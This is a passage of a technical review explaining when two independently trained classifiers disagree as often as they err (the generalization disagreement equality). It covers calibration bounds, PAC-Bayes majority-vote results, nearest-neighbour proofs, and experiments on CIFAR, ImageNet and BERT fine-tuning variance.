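Conversely, the GDE can hold when top-label calibration fails. Silva Filho and colleagues give an example with 40 inputs in which the model is class-wise calibrated but not top-label calibrated. If we treat its probabilities as an ensemble's vote shares, the disagreement rates in the four groups of inputs are 0.66, 0.48, 0.66 and 0.54, and the average errors are 0.66, 0.50, 0.67 and 0.51. Disagreement and error differ in three of the four groups, but both average 0.585.

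### One network sampled twice

These formulas use no property of the networks except their vote shares. Jiang et al. and Kirsch and Gal both note that the result therefore applies to any model that outputs probabilities, including a single network with a softmax layer. If the softmax probabilities have class-aggregated calibration, and two labels are drawn at random from them for each input, the two labels differ, on average, as often as the first is wrong.

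The error here is for a label drawn at random from the predicted probabilities, whereas people normally use a network's top label. If the probabilities are 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for frog, two randomly drawn labels differ about 49% of the time. If the true classes occur with these same frequencies, a randomly drawn label is also wrong about 49% of the time, while the top label, cat, is wrong only 33% of the time.

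The single-network case shows that the predicted error measures a model's total uncertainty, which need not involve disagreement between models. Kirsch and Gal separate the two for an ensemble whose members output softmax probabilities. Let p_k be one member's probability for class k on some input and p̄_k the average over members. Then

1 − Σ_k p̄_k² = average of (1 − Σ_k p_k²) + Σ_k Var(p_k)

The left side is the predicted error of the probability-averaging ensemble. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty within a single network, and the second is the variance between networks.

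The three networks in the first section give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, and "dog" the rest. The predicted error is 0.49, of which 0.38 comes from uncertainty within the networks and 0.11 from differences between them. If each network instead casts one vote, its own uncertainty no longer counts, and the predicted error is 0.44, all of it from disagreement. Counting disagreements between labels therefore measures predicted error only if the ensemble uses votes.

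### Approximate calibration

Real ensembles are never perfectly calibrated. Jiang and colleagues prove that the class-aggregated calibration error limits how far the two rates can differ:

|ε − d| ≤ CACE

The proof starts from the grouped formula for ε − d. Taking absolute values inside a sum can only increase it, and q is at most 1, so

|ε − d| ≤ Σ_q q |q − a(q)| m(q) ≤ Σ_q |q − a(q)| m(q) = CACE

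If the vote share can take any value between 0 and 1, integrals replace the sums.

Jiang and colleagues remark that a more refined error measure would tighten the bound by up to a factor of two, but they prefer CACE because it is easier to interpret. In fact, half of the ordinary CACE is always enough. The deviations (q − a(q)) m(q) sum to zero, so replacing the factor q with q − ½ leaves ε − d unchanged. Since q − ½ is never larger than ½ in absolute value,

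|ε − d| ≤ CACE/2

No multiple of CACE smaller than one half bounds the gap between the error and the disagreement rate in general. If every network gives the same wrong label to every input, then CACE is 2, the error is 1 and the disagreement rate is 0.

The bound can still be very loose, because CACE adds up deviations that may cancel in ε − d. The model that outputs (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) has a CACE of 0.4, so the bound on the difference is 0.2. The actual difference is 0.04, because the vote share is 0.2 too high for the second class and 0.2 too low for the third, and these deviations nearly cancel.

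### The equality without calibration

The GDE does not imply calibration. Jiang and colleagues show this with a two-class problem in which class 0 has a vote share of 0.1 on half of the inputs and 0.2 on the rest. The disagreement rates in the two halves are 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 and 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, so d is 0.25.

Let f₁ be the true frequency of class 0 in the half with a vote share of 0.1, and f₂ its frequency in the other half. In the first half, a random network is wrong with probability 0.9 on inputs of class 0 and 0.1 on inputs of class 1. Its error there is therefore 0.1 + 0.8f₁. The error in the second half is 0.2 + 0.6f₂ by the same reasoning. The average is 0.25 whenever

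0.8f₁ + 0.6f₂ = 0.2

The calibrated frequencies, 0.1 and 0.2, solve this equation, but so do infinitely many other pairs. One is f₁ = 0.25 and f₂ = 0, which gives errors of 0.30 and 0.20 in the two halves. Disagreement is 0.12 too low in the first half and 0.12 too high in the second, so disagreement and error match overall. The CACE is 0.35.

Matching error and disagreement rates therefore do not show that an ensemble is calibrated. The match may also disappear if the mix of inputs changes. In this example, if three quarters of the inputs came from the half with a vote share of 0.1, the error would be 0.275 and the disagreement rate 0.215. A calibrated ensemble would still satisfy the GDE after such a change, because its error and disagreement rates match within each half.

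### The average network and the majority vote

Disagreement estimates the error of an average network drawn from the ensemble. People often build an ensemble in order to use its combined prediction, which usually has a lower error. With two classes and calibrated votes, the majority is wrong on a fraction 1 − q of the inputs for which its class has a vote share of q. The average network is wrong on 2q(1 − q) of them:

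| Majority's vote share | Average network's error, and disagreement rate | Majority vote's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.010 |

The average network's error is 2q times the vote's error, so it is nearly twice as high when the networks are almost unanimous.

A similar limit applies to any number of classes if the vote shares have both class-aggregated and top-label calibration. Let M be the largest vote share for an input. Among inputs with the same M, the class with the most votes is wrong for a fraction 1 − M of them. The squared vote shares sum to between M² and M, so the disagreement rate on each input is between 1 − M and 1 − M², which is at most 2(1 − M). Averaged over all inputs, the disagreement rate equals the average network's error rate, so the average network makes at least as many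 errors as the vote and at most twice as many.

Averaging M over unlabelled inputs gives an estimate of the vote's accuracy. Jiang and colleagues mention that averaging an ensemble's confidence is a more obvious way to estimate accuracy than counting disagreements. Averaging requires top-label calibration and enough networks to measure the vote shares, whereas two networks are enough to compute a disagreement rate.

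Research on majority votes in PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of statistics that bounds the error of randomly chosen classifiers, had already distinguished these quantities. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for the Risk of the Majority Vote* (Lacasse, Laviolette and colleagues, 2006) compares the vote with a "Gibbs classifier", which picks one member at random for each input. Its error is the average member's error, ε. With two classes, at least half of the members must be wrong whenever the vote is wrong, so the vote's error is at most 2ε even without calibration.

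Without calibration, we can infer little more than this about the vote's error from the average error. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (Germain, Lacasse and colleagues, 2015) describes an extreme case in which slightly more than half of the votes on every input are correct. The vote is then never wrong, while the average member does little better than chance. If 51% of the votes are correct on each input, the average error ε is 0.49 and the disagreement d is 0.4998, so disagreement estimates the average member's error very well but greatly overestimates the vote's.

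Lacasse and colleagues combine the average error with the disagreement rate to get a tighter limit on the vote's error, which they later named the C-bound. For two classes and ε below ½, it is

vote error ≤ 1 − (1 − 2ε)²/(1 − 2d)

In tests on 11 datasets with AdaBoost, which trains simple classifiers in sequence, the C-bound had an almost linear relationship with the vote's error, while the average member's error had no clear correlation with it. If the GDE holds, however, d = ε and the C-bound becomes 2ε, the same as the simpler limit. The C-bound improves on that limit only when members disagree more often than they err.

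### How many mistakes two networks share

The GDE also determines how much two networks' mistakes overlap. Let b be the expected share of inputs that both networks get wrong, which Lacasse and colleagues call the joint error. With two classes, networks disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other wrong. Adding the errors of both networks counts each shared mistake twice and each disagreement once, so 2ε = 2b + d, or

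ε = b + d/2

This identity holds whether or not the ensemble is calibrated. If the GDE also holds, b = ε/2, so half of each network's mistakes are shared. With more than two classes, at least half are shared, as in the first section's example of two networks that each mislabel 100 of 1,000 images.

Networks trained independently still tend to mislabel the same images, because some images are harder than others for networks in general. If two networks each err on 10% of images in a two-class problem and the GDE holds, each network is wrong on half of the images that the other mislabels, which is five times its usual error rate.

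The overlap also explains why two networks usually form a badly calibrated ensemble, even when the GDE holds exactly. With two classes, the networks in the 1,000-image example agree on 900 images and are both wrong on 50 of these. Their ensemble is completely confident on all 900 but wrong on about 5.6% of them. The theorem requires calibration only for the vote shares over all the networks the procedure could produce.

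Another way to describe the same balance uses bias and variance. *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (2023) derives the GDE from a more general result about these two components of error. Represent each label as a list of K numbers, with a 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others. The average list over all networks is the list of vote shares, and the variance around this average equals d. The squared distance between two lists is 2 if the labels differ and 0 if they match, so the expected squared error of one network is 2ε. The usual rule that squared error is squared bias plus variance becomes

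2ε = (Brier score of the vote shares) + d

The GDE therefore holds exactly when the Brier score of the vote shares equals the disagreement rate, in which case both equal ε. For a calibrated two-class ensemble that splits its votes 0.7 to 0.3 on every input, the Brier score, the disagreement rate and ε are all 0.42.

Both identities show why the error cannot be calculated from disagreement alone. Without labels, one can measure d, but not the joint error or the Brier score. Calibration determines the values of both. Lacasse and colleagues instead use unlabelled data to estimate the disagreement rate and labelled data to bound the joint error.

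### Older bounds based on disagreement

In 2004, Madani, Pennock and Flake, in *Co-Validation*, had already used disagreement on unlabelled data to estimate error in two-class problems. They did not assume calibration, so they obtained a range of possible errors instead of a single value. Let w(x) be the fraction of networks that mislabel input x. Two networks disagree on x with probability 2w(x)(1 − w(x)), and averaging over inputs gives

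d/2 = ε − E[w(X)²]

The last term is the joint error, so this is the same identity as before. The average of a square is at least the square of the average, so E[w(X)²] ≥ ε² and d/2 ≤ ε − ε². Solving for ε gives

(1 − √(1 − 2d))/2 ≤ ε ≤ (1 + √(1 − 2d))/2

If two networks disagree on 18% of the inputs, the average error can be anywhere from 10% to 90%. It is 10% if one network in ten mislabels each input, and 90% if nine in ten do. If the ensemble is calibrated, the average error is 18%. Madani and colleagues note that the upper limit is rarely informative, since it is at least 50% and people often already know that the error is lower.

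Madani and colleagues define d as an average over independent training sets, and Jiang and colleagues say these bounds require the two runs to use independent training sets. But the algebra only requires the two networks to be drawn independently from the same distribution, so the bounds also hold for runs that differ only in their random seeds.

The range is widest for a learner that always produces the same classifier. Its disagreement rate is zero, so the bounds allow any error from 0 to 1. If the ensemble were calibrated, its error would have to be 0, because a calibrated ensemble is always correct when its members all agree.

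Madani and colleagues tried to detect stable but inaccurate learners by using the larger of the lower limit and the training error. They point out that this fails for a learner that memorizes its training data and gives every other input the same label. The training error also adds nothing for neural networks that fit their training data perfectly, because it is zero.

They tested the estimate with linear support vector machines, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, on eight text and other datasets. With random training sets, the estimate was too low on every dataset. This is expected, because the estimate is a lower limit and falls below the true error whenever some inputs are harder than others. For instance, if the GDE held with an error of 10%, the lower limit would be 5.3%.

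The estimate did better in active learning, where an algorithm chooses which examples people label. It came closer to the true error than two-fold cross-validation, which trains on half the labelled data and tests on the other half. The algorithm tended to choose difficult examples, so cross-validation tested the classifiers on unusually hard inputs. Madani and colleagues could instead measure disagreement on ordinary unlabelled examples.

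## Experiments on test data like the training data

When test images come from the same source as the training images, two networks usually disagree about as often as one of them errs. In the main experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the two rates differ by a few percent of the error rate if the networks are trained on separate examples. If they share training examples, which is more practical, the disagreement rate is about a tenth lower than the error rate. One pair of networks gives a usable estimate of the error as long as separate training runs produce networks of similar quality.

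### Networks, kernels and trees trained on separate samples

Nakkiran and Bansal's work on disagreement grew out of a study of how classifiers behave when some training labels are wrong. In one experiment, they divided the CIFAR-10 images into animals and objects, and relabelled 30% of the cats as objects. A network that fitted these labels perfectly also labelled about 30% of new cats as objects, while its labels for other animals were largely unaffected. Its labels for new images looked like new samples from the noisy process that had labelled the training set.

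If a network's labels resemble fresh draws of the true label, then a second network's label can stand in for the truth. The first network should match the second about as often as it matches the true label. Nakkiran and Bansal call this the agreement conjecture. For two classifiers f₁ and f₂ of the same type, trained on separate samples of the same size,

P[f₁(X) = Y] ≈ P[f₁(X) = f₂(X)]

The left side is the accuracy of f₁ and the right side is one minus the disagreement rate, so the conjecture is an approximate GDE. It is narrower than the GDE because it requires separate training samples, but stronger because it claims that the two sides match for nearly every pair of classifiers, not just on average. Nakkiran and Bansal state it only for "certain" classifiers and data, and say that they don't know which assumptions would make it precise.

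The first test of the conjecture used 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each network in a pair trained on its own random subset of up to 25,000 images, and the two subsets had no images in common. Networks with smaller subsets made more passes through them, so that every network received about the same number of weight updates. As the subsets shrank, the error and the disagreement rate rose together.

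The match also appeared in two quite different kinds of classifier. A kernel machine labels a new input by adding up its similarities to all the training examples, each with its own weight. Its training has a single solution, so two kernel machines can disagree only because their data differ. Nakkiran and Bansal used one kernel on CIFAR-10 and others on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. Disagreement was again close to error, though they note slight deviations in some of the kernel results.

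The other kind was the decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of questions about their features. Nakkiran and Bansal took 92 classification tasks from a public repository, each with at least 200 examples. For each task, they trained one tree on 40% of the examples and another on a different 40%, then tested both on the remaining 20%. Each tree kept splitting its training data until every group held a single example. Averaged over 100 random divisions of the data, the rate at which the two trees agreed was close to their test accuracy across the tasks, including those on which the trees did badly.

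The results for trees and kernels are evidence against any explanation that relies on stochastic gradient descent. They are consistent with Jiang and colleagues' theorem, which covers every kind of classifier, but the theorem does not explain why the vote shares of trees would be calibrated.

Nakkiran and Bansal also compared agreement with accuracy on individual images. They trained 5,000 pairs of kernel machines on CIFAR-10, using 1,000 images for each machine. Agreement and accuracy differed by 0.133 on a typical image, but by only 0.008 over the whole test set. Agreement was higher than accuracy on some images and lower on others, so the differences almost entirely cancelled out.

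Vote shares were much closer to the truth when the labels were random. In a preliminary experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Nakkiran and Bansal relabelled each zero as a one with probability 0.4. They trained 100 kernel machines, each on a random sample of 5,000 digits with new label noise. If the votes follow the label probabilities, about 60% of the machines should label a given zero correctly and 40% should label it a one. The distance between the vote shares and the label probabilities (half the sum of the absolute differences) averaged 0.036 over the test images.

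### The proof for nearest-neighbour classifiers

Nakkiran and Bansal proved a version of the conjecture for one simple method. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new input the label of the closest training example. Let T(x, x′) be the probability that the labels of two inputs x and x′ match when we draw each label from the possible labels of its own input. The proof has three steps:

1. If u is the training example nearest to a new input x, the classifier is right about x with probability T(x, u). Its accuracy is the average of T over pairs made up of a random input and its nearest neighbour.
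2. If u₁ and u₂ are the examples nearest to x in two separate training samples, the two classifiers agree about x with probability T(u₁, u₂). Their agreement rate is the average of T over pairs of neighbours of the same input.
3. Suppose these two kinds of pair have nearly the same distribution, so that the probability of any event differs between them by at most δ. Since T is between 0 and 1, its two averages also differ by at most δ.

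Accuracy and agreement are therefore within δ of each other. Calibration does not appear in the proof, which depends mostly on the assumption made in the third step.

A simple case shows how much that supposition matters. If the inputs are spread evenly along a line, two neighbours of the same point lie on opposite sides of it half of the time, so on average they are 1.5 times as far apart as a point and its neighbour. δ is then about 0.18 regardless of the number of training examples, so the theorem permits a difference of about 18 percentage points.

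Whether error and disagreement differ depends on the source of the errors. In one example, the line has length 1, each sample has 100 examples, and a single boundary separates class 0 from class 1. A classifier errs when an input and its neighbour fall on opposite sides of the boundary, which happens for 0.5% of inputs. Two classifiers disagree on 0.75%. If there is instead no boundary, and every input belongs to class 0 with probability 0.9 regardless of position, error and disagreement are both exactly 18%, because a neighbour's label has the same distribution as a fresh draw of the input's own label.

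For nearest neighbours, the equality is exact when errors come from evenly noisy labels, but it can fail when they come from a boundary between classes. The theorem makes the conjecture more plausible for networks but does not explain their results, because most CIFAR-10 photographs have an unambiguous label.

### The same data with different seeds

Jiang and colleagues asked whether disagreement still matches test error when both networks learn from the same examples, since such networks might make mostly the same mistakes and rarely disagree. The question matters in practice because separate training samples require either collecting more labels or training each network on half of the data.

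They compared four ways of making the two networks differ. The networks could have separate training data, different initial weights, the same data in a different order, or both separate data and different initial weights. For the most detailed measurements, they trained 100 networks of 18 layers in each condition, using 10,000 training images and no data augmentation. With so few images, the error rates are high:

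| Images | What differs between networks | Test error | Disagreement rate | CACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Data and initial weights | 0.336 | 0.348 | 0.044 |
| CIFAR-10 | Data | 0.341 | 0.354 | 0.049 |
| CIFAR-10 | Initial weights | 0.337 | 0.307 | 0.098 |
| CIFAR-10 | Order of the data | 0.335 | 0.302 | 0.101 |
| CIFAR-100 | Data and initial weights | 0.679 | 0.695 | 0.130 |
| CIFAR-100 | Data | 0.682 | 0.698 | 0.135 |
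| CIFAR-100 | Initial weights | 0.681 | 0.595 | 0.382 |
| CIFAR-100 | Order of the data | 0.679 | 0.588 | 0.393 |

When the networks are trained on separate data, disagreement is slightly higher than error, by 2% to 4% of the error rate. When they share training data, it is lower than error, by 9% to 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 13% on CIFAR-100. The votes must therefore be mildly underconfident with separate data and overconfident with shared data. A likely reason for the overconfidence is that networks trained on the same examples learn the same accidental patterns, and so sometimes agree on a wrong answer.

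CACE rises and falls with the gap between the two rates, as expected from the theorem, and is two to three times as large with shared data as with separate data. In every row, the gap is below the limit of CACE/2, ranging from about a fifth to two thirds of it. For example, for CIFAR-10 networks that differ only in their initial weights, the limit is 0.049 and the gap is 0.030. The CACE values are binned estimates, which can be too low, so they support the calibration explanation but do not prove that the true CACE is small.

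Jiang and colleagues also plotted calibration separately for five randomly chosen classes. These curves were further from the diagonal than the curve for all classes pooled. Calibration errors in different classes evidently offset each other in part, so it helps that the theorem needs only class-aggregated calibration.

### Small differences between training settings

An estimate of error is more useful if it can also tell a slightly better network from a slightly worse one. Nakkiran and Bansal had changed the error by large amounts, through the size of the training sample. Jiang and colleagues instead varied the training settings, each of which had two options:

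- the network's width, normal or double
- the initial learning rate (the size of the first weight adjustments), 0.1 or 0.05
- weight decay, 0.0001 or none
- the number of images per batch, 200 or 100
- data augmentation, with or without

These options allow 32 combinations. Training stopped when a network labelled every training image correctly, so the training error was zero for every combination. Jiang and colleagues trained two copies with each combination and compared the copies' disagreement rate to the test error of one copy.

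On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), the test error was typically 0.9 to 1 times the disagreement rate when the networks were trained on separate data, and 1 to 1.3 times when they shared training data. The pattern was similar for CIFAR-10 networks trained on only 2,000 images, which misclassified at least half of the test images. It also held for another family of convolutional networks with 7 to 13 layers.

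Fully connected networks, which link every unit in a layer to every unit in the next, were an exception on MNIST. Jiang and colleagues trained them with one to four layers. Disagreement differed more from test error than in the other experiments when they used the full MNIST training set, but the two matched when they used only 2,000 training digits. They do not explain the difference, but it shows that more training data and an easier task do not guarantee a better estimate.

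The correlation between disagreement and error was high across all settings, but part of it came from data augmentation. Augmented networks and unaugmented ones form separate groups, and any measure that tells the groups apart will correlate with error over the whole collection. Within each group, the correlation was usually weaker. The table gives R² for CIFAR-10, the share of the variation in test error that a straight-line relationship with disagreement accounts for:

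| What differs between networks | Without augmentation | With augmentation | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and initial weights | 0.888 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| Data | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.998 |
| Initial weights | 0.923 | 0.881 | 0.983 |
| Order of the data | 0.728 | 0.737 | 0.941 |

Ranking the settings is harder still. Jiang and colleagues compared the order of the settings by disagreement with their order by error, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the two orders match and 0 if they are unrelated. When only the order of the data differed, tau was 0.81 over all settings, 0.58 without augmentation and 0.63 with it. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.58 means that the setting with less disagreement has the lower error in 79% of comparisons, well above the 50% expected by chance. Someone choosing between two similar settings would still be wrong about one time in five.

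A high R² does not imply that the disagreement and error rates are equal. If error were always 1.3 times disagreement, R² would be 1 and every estimate would be 23% too low.

### What a pair can and cannot estimate

The theorem equates averages over many training runs, but these scatter plots use one pair of networks per setting. Jiang and colleagues were surprised that single pairs worked, because an ensemble of two networks is badly calibrated. On CIFAR-10, the calibration error (CACE) was 0.04 to 0.10 for 100 networks, 0.21 to 0.28 for five, and 0.42 to 0.46 for two. They list the success of single pairs as an open question in their conference slides.

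The CACE of two networks has a simple meaning, which removes some of the mystery. Each class gets two votes, one vote or none, and each case contributes to the error:

- A class with two votes has a vote share of 1. It is wrong whenever the networks agree on a wrong label.
- A class with one vote has a vote share of ½. Every disagreement produces two such classes. If one of them is correct, the accuracy is ½ as it should be, so the only deviation comes from disagreements in which both networks are wrong.
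- A class with no votes has a vote share of 0. One such class is the true one whenever both networks are wrong.

If two networks are both wrong on a share b of the inputs, the deviations at vote shares of 1 and ½ add up to b, and the deviation at 0 is also b. Their CACE is therefore exactly 2b, which is zero only if they are never both wrong on an input. A CACE of 0.424 means that both networks are wrong on about 21% of the images. Each network is wrong on 33.6% of the images, so 63% of one network's errors are on images that the other also gets wrong.

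The theorem requires calibration only for the vote shares over all the networks that the training procedure could produce. A pair of networks is a sample of two from that population, which is too small to estimate the vote share on any one image accurately. But the expected disagreement rate is the average, over images, of the probability that two random networks differ, so the fraction of images on which one pair differs is an unbiased estimate of it. With thousands of images, most of the random error on individual images averages out.

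How close a single pair comes therefore depends on how much the disagreement rate varies from pair to pair. Jiang and colleagues prove a limit on this variation. Suppose the GDE holds and no pair disagrees on more than κ times the sum of its two error rates, where κ is between ½ and 1. Then

Var(Dis) ≤ 2κ² Var(TestErr) + (4κ² − 1) ε²

To prove this, we square the assumed limit on disagreement and average over independent pairs. The average squared disagreement is therefore at most κ²(2 Var(TestErr) + 4ε²). Subtracting the square of the average disagreement, which equals ε², leaves the right-hand side.

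At κ = ½, the last term vanishes and disagreement varies less than error does. At κ = 1, the assumption is always true, but the limit is too loose to be useful. Even at a moderate κ of 0.6, with an error of 0.336, the limit allows a standard deviation of about 0.22, whereas the measured one was 0.015. Jiang and colleagues present the result as preliminary, and a better explanation requires knowing how mistakes on different images are related.

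### How much error varies between runs

Jordan trained 60,000 CIFAR-10 networks at each of several training lengths, the longest being 64 passes through the data. After 64 passes, the networks' accuracy on the 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points. Jordan asked whether the runs with higher accuracy had produced better networks or ones that merely happened to suit those particular images.

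Jordan split the test set in half. After short training, networks that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other. After 64 passes, this relationship had almost disappeared. The quarter of the networks with the highest accuracy on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points, and the best network on the first half was no better than average on the second. Training many networks and keeping the one with the best test score would have gained almost nothing.

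Mistakes on different images were also nearly independent. Test image 776 was labeled correctly by 36.2% of the networks, and image 796 by 60.7%. If these results were independent, 21.97% of the networks would label both correctly, and 21.83% did. Only five of the roughly 50 million possible pairs of test images departed from independence by more than 2%.

If mistakes on all images were independent, the variance of the test error would be the sum of the variances on single images, divided by n². Let w_i be the fraction of networks that mislabel image i. Any variation beyond that sum must come from networks that are better or worse in general. Jordan proves that the following is an unbiased estimate of the variance in error on the underlying distribution, that is, on an unlimited supply of similar images:

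n/(n − 1) × [Var(test-set error) − (1/n²) Σ_i w_i(1 − w_i)]

After 64 passes through the training data, the standard deviation of test accuracy between CIFAR-10 networks is 0.149 points, barely more than the 0.145 expected if errors on different examples were independent. The estimated standard deviation on the underlying distribution is 0.033 points. After only four passes, the standard deviation is 0.56 points on the test set and an estimated 0.52 on the underlying distribution. For 1,000 fully trained ImageNet networks, Jordan estimates a standard deviation of 0.034 points on the underlying distribution, almost the same as for CIFAR-10 after 64 passes.

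Calibration accounts for the variation on the test set. For two classes, Jordan's exact result is that, if the vote shares are class-wise calibrated, the expected variance on n test examples is

ε/(2n) + (1 − 1/n) Var(TestErr)

The last term refers to the underlying distribution and is usually tiny, which leaves the previous section's approximation, ε/(2n). A common alternative assumes that every image is equally likely to be misclassified. This gives a variance of ε(1 − ε)/n, which is nearly twice as large when errors are rare. On the 511 two-class versions of CIFAR-10, Jordan's formula had a mean squared error 70 times smaller than the alternative's, compared with the measured values.

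With K classes, calibration implies only that the variance is at least ε/(nK). For the ten-class networks with an error of 5.58%, the lower limit on the standard deviation is 0.075 points, about half the measured value.

These results about errors also have implications for disagreement when there are two classes, because two networks then disagree on an image when exactly one of them is wrong. If each network's mistakes on different images are independent, and the networks come from separate runs, their disagreements on different images are independent too. The standard deviation of a pair's disagreement rate is then at most √(d(1 − d)/n), where d is the expected rate and n is the number of images. For a rate of 5.6%, this limit is 0.23 percentage points on 10,000 images and 0.73 points on 1,000. With more classes, disagreement also depends on which wrong label each network chooses, and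 Jordan did not test whether that choice is independent between images.

### Where one pair is less reliable

Test error varied much more between runs in Jiang and colleagues' experiments than in Jordan's. With 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images, it had a standard deviation of 1.5 to 2.0 percentage points, and disagreement varied by 1.5 to 2.2 points. Independent mistakes on 10,000 test images could account for at most about 0.5 points, so most of the variation must have come from some runs producing better networks than others. The near-independence that Jordan found therefore cannot by itself explain why single pairs of networks gave good estimates of test error in these experiments.

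Differences in training probably explain the contrast. Jiang and colleagues used no augmentation for these networks and stopped as soon as the training accuracy reached 100%. Jordan found that short training increases the variation between runs and that augmentation reduces it. Removing augmentation and removing 80% of the training images each lowered the accuracy to about 87.5%, but the variance between runs was 3.5 times as high without augmentation as with fewer images. Jordan also found that doubling the learning rate from its best value raised the standard deviation on the test set only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but raised the estimated variance on the underlying distribution fivefold.

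A single pair still gives a reasonable rough estimate, since a standard deviation of 2.2 points is about 7% of a disagreement rate of 30.7%. Jiang and colleagues measured the benefit of extra pairs using unaugmented CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their initial weights. The difference between error and disagreement, divided by the mean of the two, averaged 11.2% with one pair and 3.4% with four. The correlation across settings improved only marginally, so one pair may be enough for comparing settings, while several are better for estimating the error itself. If the networks disagree too little on average because they share their training data, extra pairs cannot correct this, since they reduce only the random part of the difference.

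Fine-tuning can be far less stable. Jordan took two sizes of BERT, a language model from 2018, and fine-tuned each 1,000 times to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. The smaller model, BERT-base, behaved like the image networks. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the 1,725 test examples but only an estimated 0.21 on the underlying distribution. For BERT-large, the standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08 points, and some runs differed in accuracy by more than 15 points.

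Two networks whose accuracies differ by 15 points must disagree on at least 15% of inputs, because their accuracies can differ only through inputs they label differently. A good run and a failed run will therefore disagree often, even if the good network rarely errs. The disagreement between two good runs won't reflect the failed runs at all. The GDE could still hold on average over all runs of BERT-large, but estimating that average would take many pairs.

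### Later evidence

Recent papers more often build on these findings than repeat the experiments. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) cites the result of Jiang and colleagues but uses disagreement on CIFAR-10 to measure how much a tiny disturbance during training changes the final network. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) points out that neither Jiang and colleagues nor Nakkiran and Bansal give conditions under which independently trained models will agree. Error and disagreement can be equal whether both are high or both are low.

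*ODP-Bench* (2025) tests the calibration condition with ImageNet as the familiar data. It finds that class-aggregated calibration error (CACE) is much higher on two collections of unfamiliar images than on ImageNet, and that the condition fails on both collections. This supports treating familiar data as the easier case, but the lower CACE on ImageNet does not show that disagreement equals error there.

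*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares training runs by a different measure from Jordan's, the share of inputs for which one can prove that no small change to the input will alter the label. Across ten seeds, this share had a standard deviation of 28.8 percentage points, and the best and worst seeds were 83 points apart. Seeds that scored well on one set of test data also tended to score well on another, with correlations of 96.3% and 45.5% in two experiments, compared with 3.1% for accuracy in Jordan's work. Networks from different seeds can thus be almost equally accurate and still differ greatly in other respects, so the stability that makes a single pair informative about error may not extend to other properties.

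## Which data and training methods produce the equality

Disagreement equals test error on average when vote shares are calibrated, but the theorem does not explain why training should calibrate them, and Jiang and colleagues offer no theory of when it will. Two networks disagree more often than a single network errs on images that most networks label correctly, and less often on images that nearly all networks get wrong. The equality holds when these differences cancel, and both the data and the training method can prevent that.

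### Easy and hard inputs

In the simplest explanation, every network labels easy inputs correctly and picks one of the K classes at random for hard ones. A random pick matches the true label with probability 1/K and another network's label with the same probability, so error and disagreement are equal on every input. With ten classes, an error rate of 9% would mean that 10% of the inputs are hard.

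Nakkiran and Bansal tested this with 100 networks, each trained on a random 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. If the explanation were right, either all of the networks or about a tenth of them would label any given test image correctly. The measured fractions did not cluster at these two values. In Jordan's results, 36.2% of networks label test image 776 correctly and 60.7% label test image 796 correctly, which does not fit the explanation either.

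The explanation still fails if it is loosened so that networks guess among a few plausible labels. When more than half of the networks, but not all, label an image correctly, their disagreement on that image is larger than their error. If a share q of the networks is correct, the error is 1 − q and the disagreement is at least 2q(1 − q), which is larger because q is above ½. With K classes, the error is larger than the disagreement when fewer than 1/K of the networks are correct, because the error is then above (K − 1)/K, the highest disagreement possible.

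With two classes, let w be the fraction of networks that mislabel an input. Disagreement on that input exceeds error by w(1 − 2w), which is positive when w is between 0 and ½ and negative when w is above ½. The GDE holds if this difference averages to zero over all inputs. Jiang and colleagues note that a beta distribution fits the measured distribution of w well. Its density is proportional to w^(α−1) (1 − w)^(β−1), where α and β set its shape.

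Even with a good fit, the equality holds only if β = α + 1, because otherwise w(1 − 2w) does not average to zero. When β = α + 1, the vote shares also have class-aggregated calibration. The density of correct classes with vote share q is proportional to q^α (1 − q)^(α−1), and that of wrong classes to q^(α−1) (1 − q)^α, so a fraction q of the classes with vote share q are correct. An explanation of the equality has to show why training would produce β = α + 1.

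Jiang and colleagues also wondered why changing only the random seed works almost as well as changing the training data. They thought the more promising explanation was that different initial weights lead networks to rely on different features of the images. Another possible explanation is that networks that see the same data in different orders start out as if they had different datasets, and the first few steps might decide where they end up. But this doesn't explain why networks with the same data order and different initial weights disagree about as often.

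### Features in 20 networks

Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, developed this idea. They trained 20 ResNets, each on a random 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, with an average accuracy of 84.5%. They then looked for features in the activity of each network's last hidden layer:

1. For each network, they found the 50 directions in which this activity varies most across the test images (its principal components). These 50 numbers were enough to preserve the network's accuracy.
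2. They correlated the components of different networks across the test images, and counted strongly correlated components as the same feature. This reduced 1,000 components to 680 features.
3. They counted a feature as present in an image if its normalized activity there was above the 90th percentile of all the values.

A few features appeared in many images, and many others appeared in only a few. Images on which the ensemble was confident had fewer features than the rest, and low-confidence images had more of the rare ones. The images with the fewest features were typical views of their class, while those with the most showed unusual examples or angles. These findings contradict an earlier theory by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which every network correctly classifies any image that contains all the features of its class.

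Features that appeared in more images also appeared in more of the networks. Part of this link may come from how the images were counted. An image counts as having a feature if any network's version of it is active enough, so a feature found in more networks has more chances to be counted. Pairs of networks with many features in common made many of the same mistakes, while pairs with few in common varied widely in how many mistakes they shared.

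### A model with dominant and rare features

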